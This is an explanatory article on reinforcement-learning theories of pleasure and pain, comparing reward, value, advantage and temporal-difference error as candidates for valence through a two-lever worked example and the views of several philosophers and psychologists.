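# Reinforcement-learning theories of pleasure and pain

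## What valence is and what reinforcement learning computes

Reinforcement-learning theories of pleasure and pain explain how good or bad an experience feels in terms of a number that a learning system computes. In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a person or a program) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method grew partly out of psychologists' experiments on conditioning in animals, and engineers now use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The theories disagree about which number corresponds to the feeling. It could be the reward itself, the reward the agent expects, the difference between the two, or the rate at which the agent approaches a goal.

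### Valence, mood and functional valence

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. In *Valence*, the philosopher Barlassina lists elation and orgasm among the pleasant experiences and fear and misery among the unpleasant ones. A person can place tastes, aches, boredom, jokes and the satisfaction of finishing a job on one scale of how good or bad they feel, though they have little else in common.

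That scale has a sign and an intensity. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that valence is occurrent, meaning that it happens at a particular time. The pain of a stubbed toe fades and stops, whereas the belief that stubbing a toe is bad is there before and after the pain and doesn't itself hurt. Valence also motivates a creature to seek more of what is happening if it is pleasant and less if it is unpleasant, usually more strongly when the feeling is more intense. The resulting action may change the world, as when a cook lets go of a hot pan, or only the feeling, as when someone takes a pill that relieves a headache without treating its cause.

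These features help distinguish valence from things that resemble it. A chess player can know exactly who is winning and feel almost nothing about it. Someone with an addiction can badly want something, get it, know they have it, and still enjoy it very little. Williams uses cases like these to argue that valence is distinct from value judgments, preferences and satisfied desires. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning because its quantities appear to be records of value, and a record of value is not in itself a pleasure.

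The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* describes moods as diffuse, long-lasting and without an identifiable trigger. Researchers who model mood mathematically drop the last condition. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) treat mood as the cumulative effect of many good and bad outcomes, and emotion as a response to one event. Their volunteers' moods rose and fell within a single session, in response to triggers the experimenters supplied, such as lottery wins, quiz answers and feedback on puzzles. So a player's reaction to one win is an emotional response with a valence, and the player's mood is the pleasant or unpleasant tone left by a run of wins and losses.

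Functional valence is a state that does in a system what valence does in us, whether or not the system feels it. Williams uses the term for language models, where researchers have found internal states that look like pleasure or distress from the outside. The definition depends on what valence does in us, which philosophers disagree about, and nobody knows which parts of the human role are essential and which are accidents of being human. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, proposes a fairly short list of requirements. The state has to be about something, such as a current action, a stimulus or an imagined situation. It also has to motivate, perhaps through learning, an action that amounts to taking a stance on that thing. The state that makes someone stop touching a bruise qualifies, and so does the state that makes someone back away from a rearing cobra.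 The state that makes a rat turn left at a junction out of pure habit does not qualify, because it is not an evaluation of anything. Butlin tentatively adds that the state should feed into further thinking rather than trigger the action directly.

### Three readings of "corresponds to"

The claim that valence corresponds to some quantity X can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

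On the correlation reading, X rises and falls with the feelings people report. Researchers test this by periodically asking volunteers how they feel as they gamble or learn, then finding the formula that best predicts their answers. *Affective Valence Represents Value During Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint, reports the best fit from a combination of reward, prediction errors (the outcome minus what the person expected) and counterfactual comparisons (the outcome minus what another choice would have brought). Such a fit is evidence of a correlation but only weak evidence about mechanism, since ratings might follow X only because a payout drives both.

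The formula that best fits a set of mood ratings may not be the one that generated them. Carrillo and colleagues tested this by simulating mood ratings for 200 participants from known formulas and checking whether the usual comparison recovered the formula behind each set. It almost always did for the simpler formulas. When the true formula weighted good and bad outcomes differently, the comparison kept choosing a simpler, incorrect formula, even with noiseless ratings on all 75 trials.

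The computation reading makes a stronger claim, that the brain state that makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant carries X and performs X's function. The preprint moves from its fits to this reading with the hypothesis that valence represents the value of whatever caused the feeling. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) offers a version for mood. Suppose rain makes every tree bear more fruit. A foraging animal gets one pleasant surprise after another, which lifts its mood. The better mood makes each further fruit count for a little more, so the animal's expectations for all the trees catch up faster. This claim goes further than a fitted curve because it predicts that changing someone's mood should change what they learn.

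The identity reading holds that valence is the same thing as some quantity that reinforcement learning computes, wherever that quantity occurs. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that valence "just is goal-relative prediction error", much as heat is molecular motion. Physicists concluded that heat is that motion, rather than something that accompanies it, because a second property had nothing left to explain. Berg argues that an evaluation inside a learning system and a felt pleasure likewise have the same structure (a sign, a degree, a relation to goals) and the same causal role, so anyone who treats them as two things needs to give a reason. On this view, a simple program that keeps adjusting its behaviour would have a minimal sort of experience, but a thermostat would have none, because it evaluates the temperature without ever learning.

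The argument depends on the premise that no observation can separate valence from X, and the calm chess player already casts doubt on it. The fact that valence and X each have a sign and a degree is weak evidence that they are identical, since a bank balance has these too. It is also unclear what X is. Berg identifies it with the standard prediction error of reinforcement learning, but says that an agent who expects a large penalty and receives it is in a bad state, even though the prediction error is then about zero. Claiming that valence is identical to X requires a more precise account of X than claiming that the two are correlated.

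If valence is identical with X, then the brain's valence signal computes X and honest ratings should follow X. But even if the signal computes X and ratings follow it, valence may not be identical with X. None of the three readings settles whether an artificial system feels anything. Ratings and brain recordings come from people and animals, and the identity reading gives an answer for machines only to someone who has already accepted the identity on other grounds.

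### The quantities

A reinforcement learner moves through states, which are the situations it can be in. In each state $s$ it picks an action $a$ according to its policy $\pi$, a rule that gives every available action a probability. It then receives a reward and enters the next state $s'$.

The reward $r$ is the number the learner receives at each step and is trained to accumulate. In a computer program, somebody writes the rule that produces this number, called the reward function. Nobody writes one for an animal, and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks in *Evidentialism about Reward* what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us. The formalism allows several answers. For example, in one diagram in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal.

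Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, compares this with a constant interest rate. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* interprets $1 - \gamma$ as the chance of dying at each step, so a distant reward is worth less because the animal may not live to collect it.

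The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the same sum on the assumption that the agent takes action $a$ now and returns to its policy afterwards. $V$ is therefore the average of the $Q$ values, with each action weighted by how often the policy picks it. The difference between them is the advantage,

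$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. Advantages are relative by construction. Weighted by the policy, they always average out at zero, so an agent in a dreadful state still has actions with an advantage of zero or above.

Agents do not start out with correct values and have to learn them. They could wait until the end of an episode and add up what they got. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker, because it compares each estimate with the one that follows it a step later. If the estimates are right, the value of a state should equal, on average, the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state. The amount by which a single step departs from this is the TD error:

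$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The TD error is the reward just received, plus the discounted future reward the agent now expects, minus what it expected before. Some algorithms learn $Q$ instead, and their error is $r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the present step counts, and the TD error reduces to the plain prediction error, the outcome minus the expectation.

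The agent then nudges its estimate by a fraction of the error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\delta$$

The fraction $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 1$ the agent replaces its old estimate at each step with the value implied by that step, and at $\eta = 0.01$ the estimate takes hundreds of steps to change substantially.

An event and its error can differ in sign, because the error depends on what was predicted. In the textbook's example, a barista has two regular customers who each tip a dollar. One day they come in together and leave a single dollar between them. The barista has gained a dollar but expected two, so the error is $-1$. Niv reviews evidence that bursts of the brain chemical dopamine carry an error signal of this kind, which is a large part of why the TD error attracts theorists of feeling.

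Learning also reduces the errors, which average zero once the values are correct. In an unpredictable world, individual errors still occur, but the good and bad surprises cancel out over time.

### Two levers

A simple game shows how much these quantities can differ. In each round, an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8, and the right lever gives the same reward with probability 0.2. Otherwise the reward is 0. Each round ends after the reward, so there are no future rewards to add or discount.

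The first agent knows the odds but picks each lever half the time. Its $Q$ is 8 for the left lever and 2 for the right. Its $V$ before choosing is their average, 5, so the advantages are +3 and −3. Suppose it pulls the left lever and receives the reward of 10. The error measured against $Q$ is 10 − 8 = +2, because the agent had pulled the good lever and mostly expected to win. The error measured against $V$ is 10 − 5 = +5, because before choosing the agent could expect only 5. The difference between the two errors equals the advantage of the lever it pulled, here and in every row of the table below.

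A second agent always pulls the left lever, so its $V$ is 8, the same as its $Q$ for that lever. It earns an average of 8 a round indefinitely with a mean error of zero, because its error is +2 on eight rounds in ten and −8 on the other two. With a learning rate of 0.1, a win moves its estimate from 8 to 8.2 and a loss moves it from 8 to 7.2, so these changes also average to zero.

Finally, suppose a light comes on shortly after the pull whenever a payout is on its way. Once the always-left agent has learned what the light means, the state "light on" has a value of 10. When the light appears, no money has arrived, but the agent's expected payout has risen from 8 to 10, so the error is 0 + 10 − 8 = +2. When the 10 then arrives, the error is 10 − 10 = 0, so the positive error now occurs at the light instead of at the payout. On a losing round, the error of −8 also occurs earlier, when the light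 fails to come on.

| Event | Reward | V before the event | Q before the event | Advantage | Error against Q | Error against V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half agent: left pays | 10 | 5 | 8 | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Half-and-half agent: left pays nothing | 0 | 5 | 8 | +3 | −8 | −5 |
| Half-and-half agent: right pays | 10 | 5 | 2 | −3 | +8 | +5 |
| Half-and-half agent: right pays nothing | 0 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −2 | −5 |
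| Always-left agent: left pays | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Always-left agent: left pays nothing | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Always-left agent: light comes on | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Always-left agent: payout after the light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each theory of valence equates it with a different column of the table. If valence is reward, all the wins feel equally good, and the light feels neither good nor bad. If valence is represented value, the always-left agent is about as content before a losing round as before a winning one, since it expects 8 either way. If valence is the TD error, the agent feels pleasure when the light comes on and none when it receives the money. Theories of mood use several rounds, either adding up recent errors or tracking changes in expected value from round to round.

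Theories on which valence tracks the rate of progress towards a goal need a distance that shrinks over time, which the game lacks. They belong to a wider group of proposals that tie valence to a rate rather than a level. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) lists several, including one that ties valence to how fast a system reduces its prediction errors compared with how fast it expected to.

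The table also shows why happiness ratings are harder to interpret than they seem. When the always-left agent gets an unannounced payout, the error is the reward minus 8, so reward and error are perfectly correlated. No number of ratings from such a player could distinguish a reward theory from an error theory. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the expectation while holding the payout fixed. For example, a win pays 10 on either lever, but the error against $Q$ is +8 on the right and +2 on the left. An announced payout separates the theories more clearly, because the reward is largest when the error is zero.

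These quantities also differ in where zero lies, which the table does not show. If we subtract 5 from every outcome, a win scores +5 and a loss −5, and the half-and-half agent's $V$ becomes 0 and its $Q$ values become +3 and −3. Every advantage and error stays the same, so an agent learning from the new numbers would still learn to prefer the left lever. Only the reward and value columns change, and the reward for a loss goes from neutral to negative. Valence has a sign, and people can usually tell a mild pain from a faint pleasure. An account that equates valence with reward or value therefore has to explain what fixes the zero point, since this agent's behaviour would not reveal it. Errors and advantages already have a fixed zero, because an error is zero when things go as expected and an advantage is zero when an action is exactly average. Experiments would have to test whether people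 also feel neutral at that point.

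## Valence as reward or represented value

The simplest theory of valence equates it with reward. A sweet drink feels better than a watery one because it brings more reward, and a burn hurts because its reward is negative, whatever the person expected beforehand. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) accept this equation for pleasure but define happiness as the temporal-difference (TD) error. They separate the two because people can enjoy something without being happy and suffer without being unhappy.

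A closely related theory ties valence to the value a creature represents, including the value of outcomes that have yet to arrive. The light in the lever game is neutral if valence is reward, whereas the light and the payout both feel good if valence is represented value, because the agent first represents a reward of 10 as coming and then as having arrived. On either theory, an outcome that is exactly as good as expected can still feel good.

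### Pleasures that survive being expected

Someone who takes a hot shower every morning knows how it will feel and still enjoys it. An injection still hurts when a nurse announces it to the second. Likewise, the announced payout in the lever game has a reward of 10 and a prediction error of 0. In *Objective happiness*, the psychologist Kahneman (1999) agrees that comparisons with expectations are an important source of pleasure and pain, but adds that routine experiences need not be neutral. Small errors in predicting a shower are unlikely to explain its pleasantness, because they should be negative about as often as positive, and familiar showers don't alternate between pleasant and unpleasant.

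The function of pleasure is another reason to expect it to follow a level. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something useful, such as eating energy-rich food, and pain as a "stop" signal that makes it take weight off a wounded foot. To control current behavior, these signals have to reflect the body's current needs. Salt becomes more palatable to an animal that is short of sodium, and food becomes less pleasant during a meal, eventually neutral or unpleasant if the meal continues past fullness. So the reward can't be a fixed property of the food, and in the formalism the state that determines the reward has to include the eater's body.

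The same paper uses a thought experiment to separate what a person feels from the values a person has stored. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps whenever he uses that one, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which toaster he picks. His learned values for the two toasters are equal but his experiences of them differ, so the pain can't be the learned value. The case doesn't count against the theory that pain is a prediction error, because the shock surprises him every time.

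Kahneman and his co-authors argue that an episode's total pleasure or pain should be the sum of its moments, which is how a reinforcement learner with no discounting would score it, but people don't remember episodes that way. Patients having a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a lot, but their duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with the later rating. The average of the worst discomfort and the discomfort near the end had a correlation of 0.67 with it. In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The added time was mildly uncomfortable, yet those patients rated the whole procedure as less bad. A theory that equates valence with reward is compatible with this result if it is only about what people feel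 at the time, but then researchers can't test it by asking people afterwards how an episode was.

### Pleasure as a common currency

An animal may have to choose between eating and keeping warm, but calories and degrees cannot be compared directly. The physiologist Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that pleasure provides a common scale, on which the animal compares its options and chooses the most pleasant.

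Cabanac described a test of this in Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004). Volunteers first rated how much they enjoyed a video game. He then had them rate how unpleasant the cold was in a room as he cooled it. Finally, they played the game while the room got colder. He said they stopped as soon as their displeasure at the cold outweighed the pleasure of the game. If a player had rated the game +4, say, she would stay while the cold was at −3 and leave by the time it reached −5. The sum of the ratings for two unrelated experiences predicted when people would quit.

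Prediction errors couldn't guide a choice like this. Once an agent knows the odds in the lever game, its average error is zero on both levers, so the errors would give it no reason to prefer the left one. Its $Q$ values of 8 and 2 do give it a reason, and so do the advantages of +3 and −3. Cabanac's players could have been tracking how much better or worse staying was than their average choice. The need for a shared scale therefore counts against errors as a guide to choice, but the scale doesn't have to measure absolute levels.

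The currency also may not have to be pleasure. Cabanac measures pleasure in people by their ratings, so the theory could turn out false, because somebody might rate one thing higher and choose another. In animals he measures it by their choices, so no choice could contradict the theory. Williams makes the related point that an observer can summarise any consistent set of choices with a single scale, even if no such scale inside the chooser produced them. The cold-room result is some evidence for a scale inside the chooser, since the volunteers gave their ratings before they had to make the trade-off. It is weaker evidence that this scale is pleasure, since the ratings might themselves be derived from some other signal. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, finds a striking variety of candidates for the currency in the scientific literature, including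 biological fitness. Williams adds that the scalar values researchers use to explain attention and habits seem unrelated to pleasantness.

### When attractive thoughts are not pleasant

The researcher Steven Byrnes treats the currency and the pleasure as two different brain signals. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, calls the currency "valence" and the pleasantness "hedonic tone". His "valence" determines whether a thought stays in the mind. If somebody thinks "I could open the window right now" and the signal is positive, the thought persists and may lead them to get up and open it. If the signal is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches partly at random for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles into a new direction.

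In reinforcement-learning terms, he calls this signal a mixture of reward and value. Pain lowers it directly, as a negative reward would. The idea of walking to get candy raises it, as a high $V$ would, because of the candy at the end, even if the walk itself is not pleasant.

Byrnes's main example is a cold person who goes upstairs for a sweater. The thought of getting the sweater is attractive, or the person wouldn't go, but climbing the stairs in the cold isn't pleasant. Someone working on an equation can likewise think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and drop the idea without anything feeling bad. Byrnes does think hedonic tone helps determine how attractive a thought is, so while someone is enjoying a massage, the thought of staying put is attractive.

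Cabanac could explain the sweater too, since a minute on the stairs is less unpleasant than an evening of shivering. But that defence changes the theory by making the currency a forecast of pleasure, which is good during the climb even though the climb itself is unpleasant. Something like $Q$ would then determine the choice, and reward would be the better candidate for what the person feels. Byrnes argues mostly from everyday cases, but they are hard to explain with a single quantity that both determines choices and is what the person feels.

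### Value without concepts

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a view on which the feeling itself represents value. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, argues that only two accounts seem general enough to cover pains, moods and desires alike. Either valence is an intrinsic quality of experience, or it is a non-conceptual representation of value, and he prefers the second. (A rival that he discusses later, and that Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, defends, is that an unpleasant experience commands its subject to have less of it.)

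Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, explains "non-conceptual" by comparison with number. People can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting either, and many animals can make similar comparisons without any concept of number. In the same way, a bite of apple can seem good to some degree without the eater thinking "this is good". The value represented is adaptive value, meaning roughly how much something helps or harms survival and reproduction. Natural selection fixed the value of some things, such as food when hungry, damage to the body and being disliked by other people. Learning then attaches value to whatever predicts them. For example, someone who spends a night vomiting after a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. Carruthers argues that valence represents adaptive value because it carries information about that value, and because this information makes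 valence useful in deciding and learning.

On Carruthers's account of learning, valence cannot be prediction error. A person about to eat an apple expects a certain amount of pleasure. If the bite brings more or less than that, the difference is the prediction error, and it raises or lowers the value that the brain stores for apples. The brain therefore needs the pleasure before it can calculate the error. This is a good argument if the pleasure is what the brain compares with the expectation, but the brain could do the same calculation with a reward signal that nobody feels.

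Carruthers cites more direct evidence from experiments on expectation, in which expecting a wine to taste good made it taste better and expecting pain made the pain worse. If pleasure were the outcome minus the expectation, expecting more from the same wine should make it less pleasant, but the experiments found the opposite. The results are also hard to explain with the simplest reward theory, since the wine itself hasn't changed. They fit the view that valence depends on how good the brain takes the wine to be. A prediction-error theorist would have to add that the belief improved the taste by more than it raised the expectation.

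Carruthers also has an answer to cases like the calm chess player. A trainee doctor and an experienced one can both see that an injury is bad, but only the trainee finds it unpleasant to look at. According to Carruthers, both judge it bad using concepts, but only the trainee also represents it as bad non-conceptually. The chess player is a harder case, because a strong player's sense of who is winning may be quick, graded and hard to put into words, and so closely resemble a non-conceptual representation of value. Araya (2018), in *Against the “non-sensory” view of affective valence*, argues that Carruthers's signal, which is neither a perception nor a concept, is problematic whatever one thinks of the rival theories.

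### Adding a constant to every reward

Theories that tie valence to a level face a formal objection about where zero lies. Subtracting 5 from each outcome in the lever game turned losses negative. Subtracting 10 removes positive rewards from the game altogether, because a win now gives 0 and a loss gives −10. For the half-and-half agent, the numbers come out like this:

| Quantity | Original game | After subtracting 10 |
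|---|---|---|
| Reward for a win | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for a loss | 0 | −10 |
| Q of the left lever | 8 | −2 |
| Q of the right lever | 2 | −8 |
| V | 5 | −5 |
| Advantage of the left lever | +3 | +3 |
| Error against Q when left pays | +2 | +2 |
| Error against Q when left pays nothing | −8 | −8 |

The agent still learns to prefer the left lever, as it did with the smaller shift. But if valence is reward, the first game consists of pleasures and neutral moments, and the second of neutral moments and pains. If valence is represented value, an agent that was content at 5 is now miserable at −5. Daswani and Leike use this argument against defining happiness as reward, since the two problems have the same structure and the agent can detect no essential difference between them. The argument applies just as well to their own equation of pleasure with reward, though they don't apply it there.

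The argument also covers games with many steps. If every reward changes by $d$, the value of every state changes by $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots$, which adds up to $d/(1-\gamma)$. The change in the TD error is then

$$d + \gamma\,\frac{d}{1-\gamma} - \frac{d}{1-\gamma} = 0$$

With $d = -10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $-10 - 90 + 100 = 0$. The terms cancel only after the agent has relearned its values. Just after the change, the always-left agent still expects 8, so a win that now gives 0 produces an error of −8.

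It also holds only if the constant applies to everything the agent can do. Suppose the agent may walk away from the levers for a reward of 0. In the original game it should stay, because the left lever is worth 8. If someone subtracts 10 from the levers' rewards but not from the reward for leaving, the left lever is worth −2 and the agent should leave. So the sign of a reward affects behaviour when the agent has an alternative whose value doesn't shift. Cabanac's volunteers could leave, and they did so at about the point where their ratings added up to zero. But the point at which people quit marks zero only if the alternative is neutral. If the volunteers had had something delightful to do next door, they would presumably have left sooner, even though the cold would have felt no worse.

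Another reply is that reward in animals has a natural zero, even if reward in a program does not. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure with temperature. Hot and cold are different qualities whose scales meet at "neither hot nor cold", a distinctive point that people recognise and don't set by convention. They argue that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is such a point. Carruthers reports that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. He doesn't use this finding to argue for a natural zero, but zero could be the state in which neither network is responding. Subtracting 10 from an animal's rewards would then be more than a change of units, because it would mean silencing one network and activating the other.

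If someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral therefore depends on what each hand is used to. People may well have a natural zero for pleasure that works the same way, in which case it could just as easily mark the absence of a difference from the usual as the absence of reward.

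## Valence as temporal-difference error

If feeling neutral means that things are going as usual, then feeling good means that they are going better than usual. The temporal-difference (TD) error makes this idea precise by using the agent's own forecast as the standard. Its sign would determine whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and its size would determine the intensity.

### Payout and good news

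Daswani and Leike define happiness as the temporal-difference error computed from the agent's own estimate of value, $\hat V$, which may be wrong. They wanted a measure that depends only on information the agent has, so facts it hasn't learned can't make it happy or unhappy.

Because $\hat V(s)$ is the reward the agent expects plus the discounted value it expects to find next, the error splits into two comparisons:

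$$\text{happiness} = \underbrace{r - E[r]}_{\text{payout}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\left(\hat V(s') - E[\hat V(s')]\right)}_{\text{good news}}$$

Here $E$ is the agent's own expectation just before the event. The payout is the reward minus the reward the agent expected, and the good news is the change in its outlook. In the lever game, an unannounced win gives the always-left agent a payout of +2. The light also gives it +2, but as good news.

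In Daswani and Leike's example, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant hands her a free drink. As she starts drinking it, the intercom announces that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink is worth 1 more than she expected and the announcement cuts the value of her future from 100 to 20. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error is 1 − 80 = −79, so Mary is unhappy.

For Daswani and Leike, pleasure is reward and only happiness is the temporal-difference error, so someone can enjoy a taste without being happy. Summarising their view as "pleasure is prediction error" loses this distinction. Their clearest illustration is Alice, who has joined a trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure but harms people in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is in the placebo group. When an injection makes her feel wonderful, the reward is high, but the feeling is evidence that she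 got the drug. Her expected future reward falls, so she is unhappy despite the pleasure.

They add that the pains of hard labour can mean happiness for someone who expects a harvest. By their definition, this is true only if the labour raises the worker's expectations, because a farmer who already expected both the pain and the harvest has a temporal-difference error of zero.

### Luck, pessimism and an average of zero

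Payout and good news can each be positive because of luck, when a chance event turns out better than its average, or because of pessimism, when the agent's estimates were too low. Suppose the left lever pays 10 eight times in ten and otherwise nothing, so its true value is 8, but an agent that always pulls it values it at 6. A win gives an error of +4, of which 2 is luck (10 − 8) and 2 is pessimism (8 − 6). A loss gives an error of −6, which is −8 from luck and +2 from pessimism. Luck averages out to zero, so the agent's mean error is +2, the amount by which it undervalues the lever.

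As the agent learns, its estimate approaches 8 and the mean error shrinks to zero. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent has an expected happiness of zero after any history if it knows its world and values states according to the policy it follows. The expectation is zero because the value the agent subtracts is by definition the average of $r + \gamma V(s')$. If the world is also deterministic, outcomes don't vary, so the error is zero at every step.

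The proof implies that an agent that thoroughly knows its world has the same expected happiness whether that world is a paradise or a torture chamber. Daswani and Leike connect this result with people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after large gains and losses. The result is harder to accept for the torture chamber. On their account the prisoner is still in pain, because pain is negative reward, but is not unhappy on average. Similarly, they conclude that a version of Mary who fears flying and expected the plane to crash is happy when she gets the free drink, because the engine failure barely changes her outlook.

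On this account, an agent can stay happy by always expecting the worst, but its pessimism can keep it from getting more reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10, the discount is 0.9, and an agent values every state at −10 and never learns otherwise. Its error is $r - 9 + 10$, which is at least +1 at every step. But because it values all states equally, it has no basis for choosing one action over another. Pessimism can also stop an agent from discovering anything better. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or accept a reward of −1 to move to a place that gives 2 at every step. An agent that slightly undervalues the move never makes it, and its error stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent moves, which gives it an error of about −1 and then one of about +2. The second error shrinks over many steps as the agent learns.

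Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the ratings of 17,658 people who played a gambling game on their phones and reported every few rounds how happy they were. They assumed that each player expected future rounds to pay the average of the past ones, and added up each player's errors, with older errors counting for less. This sum had a mean correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the formula that the study's researchers had proposed and 0.59 for the sum of the rewards. When Daswani and Leike gave losses extra weight, the correlation for their definition rose to 0.60.

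They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so errors and rewards were nearly equal. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to their formula, which came straight from theory, while the rival formula had weights fitted to human data. Still, they cite the same study as having shown that happiness isn't reward, and in their own analysis a running total of rewards did no worse than a running total of errors. The test also bears more on moods than on single reactions, since each rating was predicted from many rounds.

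### Joy, distress, hope and fear

*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) extends the idea from happiness to emotions in general. In this theory, joy is a positive TD error and distress is a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that arise from imagining a future event. Disappointment and relief are errors that correct an earlier hope or fear, and they require the person to remember what they anticipated.

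Broekens illustrates fear with his six-year-old son, who climbed on rocks without any fear. Later his wife was very frightened when she held the boy at the edge of a ravine, although the rocks were objectively more dangerous. She imagined him falling, which produced a real negative error in her, but the boy imagined no such thing. An agent therefore needs a model of what might happen next to feel hope or fear, whereas joy and distress need only the error. Broekens uses this to explain why babies show distress months before they show fear.

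Broekens's account also answers the previous section's objection that errors average to zero and so can't guide choices. In his account, action values guide choices, and errors change those values. The mother holds on to her son because imagining the fall lowered the value of letting go, and her fear is the lowering of that value.

In people's ratings, arousal (how stirred up they are) tends to rise with the strength of valence in either direction. Broekens attributes this to the size of the error. An event that produces a large error, good or bad, is likely to grab attention, and it changes what the person is inclined to do. Attention and readiness to act both raise arousal. The explanation is natural, but a reward theorist could give much the same one, since large rewards and punishments also grab attention. It also leaves out calm pleasures, such as lying in a warm bath, which can be intense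 without raising arousal. Broekens wouldn't count the pleasure of the bath as an emotion, because for him an emotion is a reaction to an event.

Broekens and his colleagues defined fear as an anticipated temporal-difference error and simulated it in agents walking along a slippery cliff. The agents' fear was stronger when they assumed less control over their steps, simulated more possible futures, or were closer to the cliff. People's fear varies in similar ways. The simulation shows that the definition can reproduce these patterns, but it leaves open whether human fear is such an error. Broekens says that researchers still need to match simulations to data on the intensity of people's emotions.

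A consequence of the theory that is easier to check against experience is that an agent stops fearing an outcome once it has fully worked that outcome into its values, because imagining it then produces no error. Fear can last only while the agent is still learning or uncertain. This fits a hiker on a narrow path, whose fear fades over a couple of hours as slipping comes to seem less likely. It fits less well with people who dread a painful procedure that they know is coming. Broekens could say that they are unsure how bad it will be, but then their dread should lessen as they become more certain that it will be very bad.

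### Frustration and desire

*Painful intelligence* (Hyvärinen, 2024) is about mental rather than physical pain, and starts from the assumption that frustration is its main cause. The basic quantity in the chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* is reward loss, which is the expected reward minus the reward obtained, or zero if the agent got at least what it expected. An agent with an even chance of getting 10 pieces of chocolate or none expects 5, so getting none is a loss of 5.

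Reward loss arises only when a reward was due, so Hyvärinen uses the more general prediction error, which also covers bad news about the future. For example, a cleaning robot that earns rewards for removing dust is heading to a very dusty room and finds the door locked. It wasn't due any reward in the corridor, but its expected future reward drops. A person is frustrated in the same way on hearing that next month's party is cancelled.

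Hyvärinen also considers the simpler idea that an agent suffers when its state has a low value, but this runs into the zero-point problem. Comparing outcomes with the agent's expectations avoids this problem. A robot too primitive to predict anything could enjoy every speck of dust it found, but it could not be frustrated, because frustration requires prediction.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder reached a similar view of pleasure from the theory of perception. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (2001), he treats pleasure as a kind of sense, roughly as vision is, that detects a rise in how well a person's intrinsic desires are being satisfied overall, while displeasure detects a fall. Intrinsic desires are desires for things wanted for their own sake. Behme, reviewing Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, explains that someone can feel joy without knowing that it represents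 a jump in satisfied desires, just as someone can be aware of water without knowing that it is H₂O.

Schroeder holds that pleasure is a sense and can therefore be wrong. He treats the pleasure of a daydream as a misrepresentation, because nothing the dreamer wants has happened. For Broekens, the same daydream produces a real temporal-difference error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure gives a harder case for Schroeder, in which people with addictions satisfy a craving but get no pleasure from it.

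Schroeder's two works differ on what the rise is measured against. According to Leonard Katz's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, *Three Faces of Desire* uses prior expectation, which brings the book close to the TD error. In the 2001 paper, Schroeder has no firm view but suggests an average over the "not-too-recent, not-too-distant past". The two standards give different results whenever someone can see a change coming. If a person's satisfaction has averaged 5 for months and she knows that today's will be 10, the rise is 5 relative to her past average and zero relative to her expectation.

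### Pleasures that hold no surprise

The obvious objection to the error view is that fully expected experiences can still feel good or bad, as with the morning shower and the announced injection in the previous section. Katz makes a similar complaint about Schroeder's book, which doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures or pleasant relaxation. Defenders of the error view have several replies.

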